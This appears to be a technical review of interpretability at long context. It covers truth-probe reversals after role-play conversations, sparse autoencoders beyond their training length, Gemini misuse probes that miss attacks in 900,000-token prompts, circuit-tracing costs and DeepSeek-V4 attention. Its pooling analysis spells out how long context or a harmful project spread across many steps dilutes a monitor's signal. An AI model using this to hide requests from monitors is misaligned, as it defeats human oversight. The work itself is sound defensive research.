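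They then trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If φ(*q*, *a*) is the probe's score for answer *a* to question *q*, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the true and false answers, the margin over a set of questions *Q* is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \left[\varphi(q, a^{+}) - \varphi(q, a^{-})\right].$$

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall. A negative one means that the direction has reversed.

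In one experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then answers two questions falsely. After these three exchanges, false answers to new science questions scored higher on the probe than true ones. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general factual questions was 99.0% without the game and 11.8% after it. The probe had probably found a direction for the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than a direction for truth itself.

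Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples, so it had to find a direction that marks true answers even when the model is supposed to answer falsely. They tested it by replaying two prewritten conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, previously published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

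The second probe also reversed, but only on questions about the topic of the conversation. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed a similar pattern.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
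| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

A lie detector built on this probe would therefore classify false claims about chakras as true just when the model had started making them. The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the test treats denying conscious experience as the factual answer, which is disputable. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation partly for this reason.

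Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to probe partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations. This favoured layers where those questions stayed stable, so their stability is slightly less impressive than it looks. But the contrast between generic and topical questions appeared in every later layer where the probe could detect factuality at all.

### The role matters more than the length

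Lampinen and colleagues measure conversations in turns, not tokens, but their experiments still give some idea of how length matters. The opposite-day reversal took only three short exchanges, so a reversal does not require a long context. A long text also does not seem to be enough to cause one. In another test, the model's previous message was a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The prompt had asked for ten pages, so the story probably ran to thousands of tokens, yet the margin for questions about it hardly changed. A story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious had more effect, but much less than the conversation about consciousness.

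In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin also reversed repeatedly, depending on which side Gemma was supposed to be playing. In the chakras conversation, the margin moved partway back after a single added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. These results support Lampinen and colleagues' explanation that the representations follow the role the model is playing. A probe could therefore stay accurate through a long document and fail after a brief conversation. Long contexts add risk mainly because they give the model more opportunities to settle into a role.

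Gemma's representations changed in much the same way when it wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation, so the effect didn't depend on replaying someone else's words.

The evidence comes from a small set of conversations and mostly from one model family. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker effect, and the 4-billion one showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B. That model scored 52.2% on the consciousness questions before any conversation, close to chance, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal. The evidence that truth directions reverse in longer, more natural conversations therefore comes from Gemma 3.

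They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labelled examples by requiring consistent scores for opposite answers. It was less reliable. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified generic questions well without a conversation, but after a long conversation even these often scored below chance on such questions.

The main experiments read the model's state after the answer, so they cannot show that the direction influences what the model says. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the state just before the answer and pushed the state along it. With no preceding conversation, this made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it less likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, the push still made "yes" more likely. A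 researcher who tested the intervention only there would wrongly conclude that it was safe to use in long conversations generally.

### Sixteen words on a grid

Lampinen and colleagues relate their findings to an experiment by Park and colleagues (2025), in which a prompt rearranged the representations of ordinary words. Park and colleagues placed 16 words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid. The 1,400-token prompt listed the words in the order a random walk over the grid reached them, and only that order showed which words were neighbours.

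As the walk went on, the model got better at continuing with a valid neighbour. Its average internal state for each word also changed, and the 16 averages, plotted in two dimensions, came to form the same grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the prompt and that this allows it to predict the next word. If so, a word's representation late in a long prompt could have a meaning that no short-prompt study would reveal.

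Critics who repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B argue that the model can predict a valid next word using ordinary induction circuits, without representing the grid. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction head that promotes whatever followed "apple" earlier will always give a valid answer.

Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads sharply reduced accuracy, but the average states still formed a grid. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads disrupted the grid and stopped accuracy from improving with more context. Switching off random heads did little damage.

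The critics explain the grid as a side effect of the previous-token heads. Because of these heads, the state at "apple" always contains traces of the word before it, which is one of its neighbours on the grid. The average state over many occurrences therefore contains traces of all its neighbours. In a toy model, the critics gave each of the 16 words a random vector and mixed it once with its neighbours' vectors, which alone was enough to produce the grid.

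The experiment with induction heads is good evidence that a grid in the model's states isn't enough for good predictions. It doesn't rule out that the grid helps, because the heads that produce the grid also supply the information that induction needs. The critics acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the sequence, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Still, induction explains the accuracy without any new mechanism, and the toy model makes the grid much less surprising.

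If the critics are right, the change is harmless for most probes. The state at "apple" would still lie along the usual direction for "apple", with a little of its neighbours' directions added, and each direction would keep its meaning. The reversal in Gemma is more serious because it changes which of two answers scores higher. It might also have a simple cause, such as attention heads copying forward the model's earlier claims about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues have not identified the mechanism, but switching off Gemma's induction heads after the chakras conversation would be a good first test.

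### Sparse autoencoders past their training length

Features from sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes, because researchers usually name a feature by looking at short passages where it is active. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this practice assumes the feature means the same thing throughout a text.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, tested part of this assumption. They released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained on documents cut to 1,024 tokens. An autoencoder rebuilds a state *x* as

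$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *z*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the state matches that feature, and *b* is a constant vector. He and colleagues set the threshold θ so that an average of 50 features were active at each token of the training text.

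They then ran the autoencoders on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. They report that the decline in quality levels off at around 8,192 tokens, which is also the longest length they tested. The documents came from a different collection than the training text, so some of the extra error may be due to that difference rather than to length.

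This is encouraging for an eightfold increase in length, but 8,192 tokens is less than 1% of a million. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that features keep their meaning. Even if an autoencoder rebuilt Gemma's states perfectly after the chakras conversation, a feature labelled "true statement" could be active on false ones. A rare feature that matters for safety could also fail without changing the average error much.

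In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for five Gemma 3 models, including the 27-billion-parameter one that Lampinen and colleagues used. They measured reconstruction quality on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and how often each feature was active across 50,000 sequences of the same length. Someone could run these autoencoders while replaying the chakras conversation to see which features reverse in meaning.

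Even a feature that keeps its meaning becomes harder to use in a long prompt. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 for unimportant reasons. It will be active at least once in about 10% of 1,024-token prompts, so an auditor might reasonably investigate each case. In a million-token prompt, it will be active about 100 times. The auditor then needs a rule for combining token-level readings into one decision about the prompt, and a rule that works on short prompts can fail badly on long ones.

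### Probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on inputs close to the million-token limit. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. The main training set had 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn into attacks. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version of each that did best on a separate set of short prompts. They also used that set to choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

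For the long test, they surrounded ordinary coding requests with the contents of code repositories, producing harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

Each probe scores every token and then pools the scores into one number for the prompt. The table shows how often each type missed an attack and how often it raised a false alarm on harmless prompts. The last two rows are for language models instructed to classify the prompt.

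| Method | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
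| Attention probe, highest single token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The first two probes almost stopped working on long prompts. Their false-alarm rates were low because they had stopped raising alarms, which could give an operator the impression that all was well.

### How pooling loses a request

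The linear probe takes the average

$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the state at token *j*, *w* is the learned direction and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score +10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (500 − 450)/500 = +0.1, so the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is (500 − 899,950)/900,000, or about −0.999, and the attack passes.

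The request has the same scores in both prompts, but in this example the average drops below zero once the prompt exceeds 550 tokens. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would average −1, only 0.0006 below the harmful prompt's average. Ordinary differences between code repositories would easily hide a gap that small.

An attention probe should do better, because it learns which tokens matter. Each of its heads has a query vector *q* and a value vector *v*, and computes

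$$f = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot y_j}},$$

where *y*<sub>j</sub> is the state at token *j* after a small network has processed it. The probe adds up the results of its heads. This is a softmax, so it suffers the same dilution as the model's own attention heads.

Suppose the attention scores of the 50 harmful tokens are 5 higher than those of the other tokens, and the values are still +10 for harmful tokens and −1 for the rest. In a 500-token prompt, the harmful tokens receive 94% of the attention weight, and the output is +9.4. In a 900,000-token prompt, they receive 0.8%, and the output is −0.9, so the probe misses harmful text that it would detect in a short prompt.

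A margin of about 7.5 instead of 5 would bring the output back to zero, and a larger one would raise an alarm. Training only on short prompts is unlikely to teach a probe the larger margin, because 5 is already more than enough for them. This may be why training on long prompts reduced missed attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%. Kramár and colleagues report that training on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, because the internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

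The 1.3% miss rate may not be directly comparable with the other results. A different team member ran the long-context training experiments. The other probes' miss rates fit a test set of 231 long attacks, but this probe's more exact rate, 1.34%, does not correspond to a whole number of attacks out of 231. The improvement is far too large for this to matter much, but comparing 1.3% with 3.0% would be unwise.

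### Why taking the maximum raises false alarms

The cheaper solution is to stop averaging over the whole prompt. A design that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax takes each head's highest value at any token:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j .$$

Adding unrelated code can raise this score but cannot lower it, because the score is a maximum over tokens. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm. A 500-token prompt then has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Keeping the longer prompt's rate at 1% would require a per-token chance of about one in 90 million, which is too low to verify on a small set of short prompts.

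Measurements show the same trade-off. When Kramár and colleagues pooled an attention probe's scores by taking their maximum, the probe missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts, but on only 1.1% of short ones.

The design they selected for further experiments takes an average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest window:

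$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad f = \max_t\, \bar v_t,$$

with attention weights α<sub>j</sub> and token values *v*<sub>j</sub>. If the weights are equal, a single stray token at +10 among nine at −1 gives a window average of only +0.1. Ten consecutive harmful tokens give +10, so a threshold between the two can tell them apart. A single maximum gives +10 in both cases.

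This probe, which was never trained on long prompts, missed 3.0% of long attacks (seven, if the test set had 231) and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. The balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues gave less weight to missed attacks in choosing the threshold, the same probe missed 10.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 0.4% of harmless long prompts. With the same weighting, the averaging probe missed every long attack.

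Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, the search also produced a probe that uses the highest value in the prompt, along with the lowest. This probe missed 4.8% of long attacks, with 1.7% false alarms. The windowed probe is stronger evidence that short training data are enough, because the automated search received feedback from some long prompts.

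### A local signal, and meaning that builds up

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, but the windowed probe's success is strong evidence that the model's states at the harmful request still distinguished it from ordinary code. Unlike Gemma's truth direction, the directions that marked attacks on short prompts largely kept their meaning, and the averaging probe failed mainly because of how it pooled the states.

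Some of this result was guaranteed if Gemini works like most language models, in which later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. A request placed before the code would then have the same states as it would in a short prompt. Only requests placed after a lot of code show whether the states survive a long context. If the three positions were equally common, each had about 77 attacks, so even if all seven misses came from requests at the very end, the probe would have caught 91% of the attacks in that position.

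The long and short attack sets used different requests, so the lower miss rate on long attacks (3.0%, against 8.6% on short ones) doesn't mean that length made detection easier. Long prompts can also defeat monitors other than probes. Flash Lite, which reads the text itself, missed more than half of the long attacks.

The test was also easy in that each long prompt contained a short, complete request surrounded by unrelated code, and the probe needed only to find that request. An agent's transcript might instead contain thousands of steps that look harmless individually but together form an attack. If a thousand mildly suspicious tokens each score +1 and are spread evenly among 899,000 that score −1, the overall average is still about −1 and no window of ten tokens averages more than −0.8, so neither way of pooling detects anything.

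A probe can detect such a pattern only if the model has combined the evidence at some token. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, show that models sometimes do this. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and trained probes on its state at the last token only. The probes predicted the order of magnitude of the number the model was about to write with more than 90% accuracy. Reading one token avoids pooling, but it works only if the model's attention has brought the information there. A model clearly needs to gather information about the series to predict the next number, but it has less need to work out whether the past 900,000 tokens amount to an attack.

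Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations in which harmful intent emerges over several turns, but not in the long-prompt test. The windowed probe missed 26% of these, about three times its rate on short single requests. Lampinen and colleagues found that directions can reverse in conversations that develop gradually, whereas unrelated code gives a model no new role to play. A harder test would spread one harmful project over a long agent transcript, with no single step that reveals it, and record the probe's score at every token. If the score rose at some point but the pooled result didn't, the pooling would have caused the miss. If the score never rose, the researchers would have to find out whether the model had failed to recognise the project or had come to represent it as acceptable.

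## What it costs to trace a circuit through a long prompt

The compute needed to run a probe on every token grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Tracing a circuit takes more compute because it requires finding which tokens passed information to which others, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the length.

### Storing the attention weights

A head's full table of attention weights has a row for each token that attends and a column for each token it might attend to. At 100,000 tokens, the table has 10 billion entries and takes 20 GB in a 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per entry. The last column below covers all 272 heads of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which Rosser and colleagues describe as having 34 layers of 8 heads.

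| Context length | One head | 272 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MB | 544 MB |
| 10,000 | 200 MB | 54 GB |
| 100,000 | 20 GB | 5.44 TB |
| 1,000,000 | 2 TB | 544 TB |

Rosser and colleagues give 3.84 TB as the total at 100,000 tokens, which would correspond to 192 heads rather than 272, and they don't explain the difference. Either total could be reduced by not storing empty entries. Half of each table is empty because tokens cannot attend to later ones, and Gemma 3 uses sliding-window attention, which leaves some tables almost entirely empty at this length. But a single head that attends to all of a million tokens still needs 1 TB, even without the empty half.

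Researchers sometimes need only a few rows of the table. One row at a million tokens takes 2 MB, so the last token's rows for all 272 heads take 544 MB. The retrieval score needs only the rows for the answer's tokens, which makes it practical to compute at 50,000 tokens. Tracing is harder when information takes several hops. If the last token attends to token 600,000, the researcher also needs that token's rows, then the rows of whatever it attended to, and the trace can soon cover much of the prompt.

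### Patching a long prompt

Activation patching needs no table of weights, but it needs repeated runs of the model. A common shortcut uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, work out its cost. For a model with *S* layers, states of *d* numbers and MLPs *f* times as wide, the main terms for one prompt of *n* tokens are

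$$12\,S\,n\,d^2(2+f) \;+\; 12\,S\,n^2 d .$$

The squared term is larger than the linear term once *n* exceeds *d*(2 + *f*), or about 24,600 tokens if *d* is 4,096 and *f* is 4. For a model of that size, a million-token prompt takes about 40,000 times as much compute as a 1,000-token prompt.

Yin and colleagues propose running the model once on each prompt, recording the activity of its parts, and fitting a regression that predicts later parts from earlier ones. Longer prompts increase the compute needed for the runs but not for the regression. They report circuits about as accurate as the gradient method's, using much less compute, on 16 synthetic cases and the indirect-object task. But the regression finds parts whose activity varies together, and Yin and colleagues do not claim to recover the causal effect of each connection. The method also produces one circuit for a whole set of prompts,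 so it couldn't explain a single decision in an agent's transcript.

Patching also requires a second prompt that differs from the first only in the relevant detail. Such a prompt is easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John. In a code repository, renaming a variable in one place breaks the code unless the researcher renames it everywhere. If the new name has a different number of tokens, everything after it also changes position. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* avoids the second prompt by tracing each circuit from a single run. Its method also accounts for competition between tokens in the softmax, which would be useful for long prompts, but the paper demonstrates it on short indirect-object sentences.

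Many automated searches save work by assuming that a circuit is the same at every token position, an assumption Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Without it, a model with 272 heads has about 33,000 possible attention links in a 15-token prompt and 136 trillion in a million-token one.

Even a researcher who could test every link might find that no single link matters much. If a repository mentions a function's return type in 1,000 places, removing any one mention probably leaves the answer unchanged, because the model can get the same information from the others. The researcher would have to remove the mentions in groups, without knowing in advance which belong together.

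### Attribution graphs past a hundred tokens

Attribution graphs have a node for every active feature at every token. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for active features in the low hundreds per token. At 200 per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,000 feature nodes and a million-token prompt has 200 million. Computing the full graph takes a backward pass for each feature node. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, which would still leave 20 million for a person to interpret.

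For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a version that starts at the output and repeatedly expands only the most influential nodes, up to a chosen number. This limits the computation, but it works well only if a few nodes have most of the influence. Their usual pruning keeps enough nodes to account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. If 1,000 mentions of a return type contributed equally, the graph would have to keep about 800 of them.

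Lindsey and colleagues left graphing prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work. The later *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* presents evidence only from short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and makes no claim about long chains of reasoning.

Work in 2026 has made the graphs easier to use. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which is slow by hand. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and graphs, now supports graphs with nodes for attention as well as MLPs, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. These graphs also show which query and key features contributed to an attention link, information that the Aunt Sally example lacked. So far they cover one model, with 1.7 billion parameters. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work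 for long answers by tracing only selected tokens of the model's reasoning and building a compact graph for each sentence. These methods reduce labour or fill gaps, but the number of active features still grows with the prompt.

Another approach is to change the model so there is less to trace. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further with a penalty on the number of attention links. Loss increased slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2, which kept 0.22% of its links, and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, which kept 0.44%. Circuits for specific tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections.

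The training sequences were 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A head that still kept 0.44% of its links at a million tokens would have about 2 billion of them, so the share would have to keep falling as the prompt grew for tracing to stay practical. The retrained model's circuits may also differ from the original's, even though the two models predict text about equally well.

### Searching for the important blocks

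Rosser and colleagues' method, Stream, leaves the weights alone and looks for the attention links that matter in one prompt. It groups tokens into blocks, typically of 32, and finds the *k* earlier blocks that each block attends to most strongly. For the last block of a 1,048,576-token prompt, with *k* = 4, the search works like this:

1. Divide the text into four stretches of 262,144 tokens.
2. Cut each stretch in half, which gives eight.
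3. Take the first block of each half as a sample. Score the half by the largest dot product between any query in the last block and any key in the sample.
4. Keep the four halves with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat the halving, scoring and discarding until each remaining stretch is a single block.

This takes 104 comparisons (13 rounds of eight) instead of one for each of 32,768 blocks. Memory use grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and time grows only slightly faster.

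Sampling makes the search fast, but it is also the weak point. In the first round, the search uses 32 sampled tokens to represent a stretch of 131,072. If the relevant sentence is elsewhere in that stretch and the sample scores low, the search discards the sentence without scoring it. A larger *k* makes the stretches shorter and the samples more representative, but the search then keeps more links.

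To choose *k*, the researchers run the model with only the selected blocks available and look for the smallest *k* at which it still writes the same two tokens in a row. They leave the first three layers unpruned because attention there is spread more widely. Pruning therefore doesn't simplify any part of a circuit in those layers, such as an early previous-token head.

On reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Stream pruned 97 to 99% of the links. On needle tests of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it pruned 90 to 96%, and the route to the needle remained visible. This pruning saves a lot of memory but leaves many links to interpret. A head has about 50 million possible links at 10,000 tokens, so keeping 1% leaves 500,000. At 20,000 tokens, keeping 4% leaves about 8 million.

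Rosser and colleagues came closest to tracing a circuit in a 1,000-token needle test. The model found the needle with *k* = 6 but not with *k* = 3, so they removed the *k* = 3 links from the *k* = 6 set. The remaining links suggested two routes from the needle to the output, one through a pair of blocks in the middle of the prompt and one through the last few blocks. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claim about these routes, and Stream doesn't trace what the MLPs do.

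### Is matching two tokens enough?

Matching only two tokens is a weak test. In a reasoning trace, the next two tokens may be predictable from the last few words. The model could then lose nearly all its long-distance links and still pass. The needle test is stricter because the tokens have to come from the needle. But different heads copy different words of a needle, so the links that are enough to copy "eat a" might not be enough to copy "Dolores Park".

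Rosser and colleagues checked this by increasing *k* and counting how many tokens matched. Once the pruned model reproduced two tokens, it typically reproduced the entire output at any larger *k*, so the criterion is a reasonable guide to output in the cases they tried. It doesn't show that the pruned model produces the output the same way the original does, since other heads can take over when researchers remove part of a model.

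Pruning also reduces dilution, because Stream discards links before the softmax and the remaining tokens share all the attention weight. Suppose the relevant token has an attention score 8 higher than each of 19,999 equal distractors. It gets 13% of the weight in the full prompt, but 79% if pruning leaves only 800 tokens, including the relevant one. A route that carried a weak signal in the original run can then look sufficient to produce the answer. A researcher would have to cut that route and leave all the other links in place to find out whether it mattered in the original run.

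The method also removes a larger share of the context for later tokens. Every block keeps the same number of earlier blocks, *k*, but blocks near the end of the prompt have more earlier blocks to begin with. With heavier pruning, the model failed to retrieve needles near the end of prompts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting *k* vary. When *k* is fixed, a failure near the end of a long prompt may be caused by the pruning rather than by the model.

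### Thought anchors and receiver heads

For long reasoning, sentences may be a better unit of analysis than tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look for sentences that influence the rest of a model's reasoning unusually strongly, such as one that chooses a plan. One part of the method, as Rosser and colleagues describe it, averages the attention weights between each pair of sentences. With 20 tokens to a sentence, a 10,000-token trace has about 125,000 pairs of sentences, compared with 50 million pairs of tokens. At a million tokens, the table of attention weights for one head would shrink from 2 TB to 5 GB, although software would still have to compute the token weights in pieces to get the averages.

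A receiver head concentrates its attention on a few of these sentences. To find them, researchers add up the attention each sentence gets from later text in each head and calculate the kurtosis of the totals, which is high when a few are far above the rest. Rosser and colleagues used 32-token blocks instead of sentences and had GPT-4o label each block by its role in the reasoning.

Blocks that set up the problem or gave the final answer received the most attention from later text. Rosser and colleagues suspect this is partly due to the attention sink at the beginning and heads' preference for recent text at the end. In longer traces, attention also peaked at planning, expressions of uncertainty and self-checking, while calculation dominated in shorter ones.

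This search picked out different heads at different context lengths, a result that Rosser and colleagues treat with caution. The difference might come from the choice of measure. A head that gives all its attention to one block has a kurtosis of about 90 when there are 94 blocks (3,000 tokens) and about 310 when there are 313 (10,000 tokens). A head that attends to one block in every paragraph would show no such increase, because it attends to more blocks as the text grows. The two heads could therefore swap places in the ranking even if neither changed its behaviour. Comparing each head's score with the score the same behaviour would produce at another length would help separate this effect from a real change.

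Attention is also only indirect evidence of influence, since a head can attend to a sentence and pass on very little information from it. A more direct test is to replace a sentence, let the model continue from there and compare its final answers. This test needs no access to the model's internals but requires many new runs for each sentence.

### Following an answer back through the reasoning

Reasoning makes tracing harder even when memory is not a constraint. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, tested a standard attribution method, which scores how much each earlier token contributed to an answer. Qwen3-8B had to find several items scattered through a long text. The top-scoring tenth of the input contained 26% of the relevant input tokens when the model answered directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first, although it still answered correctly. A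 random ranking would have recovered 10%.

The reasoning received the scores because the model had already copied what it needed from the prompt into that text, and the answer depended directly on the copy. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) makes the same objection to methods that connect an answer straight to the prompt, and builds a graph that includes how generated text influences later generated text.

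Following influence back through each reasoning token separately is slow. For *M* target tokens and *N* tokens of context, the work grows with *M* × *N*, and Pan and colleagues report that one classic method can take over 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output. Their faster method treats a whole span of tokens, *S*, as one target. Within one attention head, token *j*'s contribution to the span is

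$$F_{j \to S} = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} a_{ij},$$

where *v*<sub>j</sub> now includes the head's output matrix. Since *v*<sub>j</sub> is the same for every token in the span, the software can add up the attention weights first and do the expensive vector calculation only once for each source token. It first scores the tokens that contributed to the answer. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target and repeats the process, which moves the attribution back towards the original input. Pan and colleagues report that the method is more than 130 times as fast as existing ones, and that even one such step back improves the attribution.

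Summing over the tokens can hide a passage that matters to only one of them, if the others cancel its effect. The method also identifies influential input tokens but not the circuit that used them. It could still make circuit tracing easier by narrowing a million tokens to a few passages. A researcher would then trace the links among those passages while running the model on the full prompt, because cutting the rest would change the dilution and the distances between tokens.

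## Million-token models whose attention works differently

The tracing methods above assume that an attention link joins one token to one earlier token and that a head can attend to any earlier token. Neither assumption always holds in two open models built for million-token contexts. DeepSeek-V4 merges older tokens into shared entries, and Kimi K3 replaces about three quarters of its attention layers with a fixed-size memory.

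Such designs are mainly meant to reduce the memory and computation that attention needs. Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, calculate that at a context length of a million tokens, the largest Qwen3.5 model has to load 15 GB of cached keys and values for every token it writes. Most of that model's layers already use a less resource-intensive kind of attention.

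### How DeepSeek-V4 reads a million tokens

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer, which the model interleaves. In a selecting layer (Compressed Sparse Attention in the report), attention works like this:

1. The layer merges the cached information for every four tokens into one entry. The entry is a weighted average, and each coordinate has its own weights, so one coordinate can come mostly from one token and the next coordinate from another. Neighbouring entries overlap, and each draws on eight tokens.
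2. A small network, which I-scores each earlier entry against the current token, acts as a selector. For token *t* and entry *s*, it computes

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(q_{t,h} \cdot k_s\right),$$

where *h* runs over the selector's own heads, *q* and *k* are its queries and keys, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

3. The layer keeps the highest-scoring entries and ignores the rest. All of its attention heads share this selection.
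4. Each head applies a softmax to the selected entries, together with a sliding window of recent tokens that the layer has not merged.

A coarse layer (Heavily Compressed Attention) merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry. It has no selector, so its heads attend to all the entries as well as to a sliding window.

Ho and colleagues count 21 selecting layers and 20 coarse layers in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. At a million tokens, each selecting layer has 250,000 entries, and the model reads 512 of them for each token. Each coarse layer has about 7,800 entries, and the model reads them all.

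### Less dilution, and a cut-off

The table applies the earlier dilution examples to these layers at a million tokens. In both examples, the relevant entry scores 8 above the average distractor. The distractors' scores are all equal in one and vary in the other. The calculations leave out the sliding window and assume that the selector ranks entries in the same order as the heads would.

| | Ordinary attention | Selecting layer | Coarse layer |
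|---|---|---|---|
| Entries available | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 7,800 |
| Entries read | 1,000,000 | 512 | 7,800 |
| Relevant entry's weight, equal distractors | 0.3% | 85% | 28% |
| Relevant entry's weight, varied distractors | 0.04% | 0.8% | 5% |

With equal distractors, the selector almost eliminates dilution. With varied distractors it helps much less, because the 512 entries it keeps include the strongest distractors. Merging alone would raise the weight to 0.16%, and selection raises it about fivefold from there. The figures for the coarse layer are probably too optimistic, since they are calculated as if a relevant token kept its full score after the layer averaged it with 127 others.

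The selector also introduces a failure that ordinary attention doesn't have. An entry ranked 513th gets no weight, however close its score is to the 512th. In the example with varied distractors, an entry must score about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to be selected at 40,000 tokens, and about 2.9 at a million. Later layers cannot amplify a signal that the selector has removed, although another layer may select the same entry.

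A short-prompt study would miss this selection step. In V4-Flash, the selector keeps 512 entries of four tokens each, or 2,048 tokens in total, so it has nothing to discard on a shorter prompt. On a prompt of fewer than 128 tokens, a coarse layer has no complete entry and reads only its sliding window. If the sentence about Mary and John took 15 tokens, the last token would have three merged entries available in each selecting layer and none in each coarse layer. Most of any circuit found on that sentence would run through the sliding windows, which cannot reach a name 100,000 tokens back.

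### Retrieval heads that cannot point at one token

The copying score for retrieval heads credits a head when its largest attention weight falls on the token the model is about to write. Outside the sliding window, a head in DeepSeek-V4 can only put weight on merged entries, so the score has no direct equivalent there.

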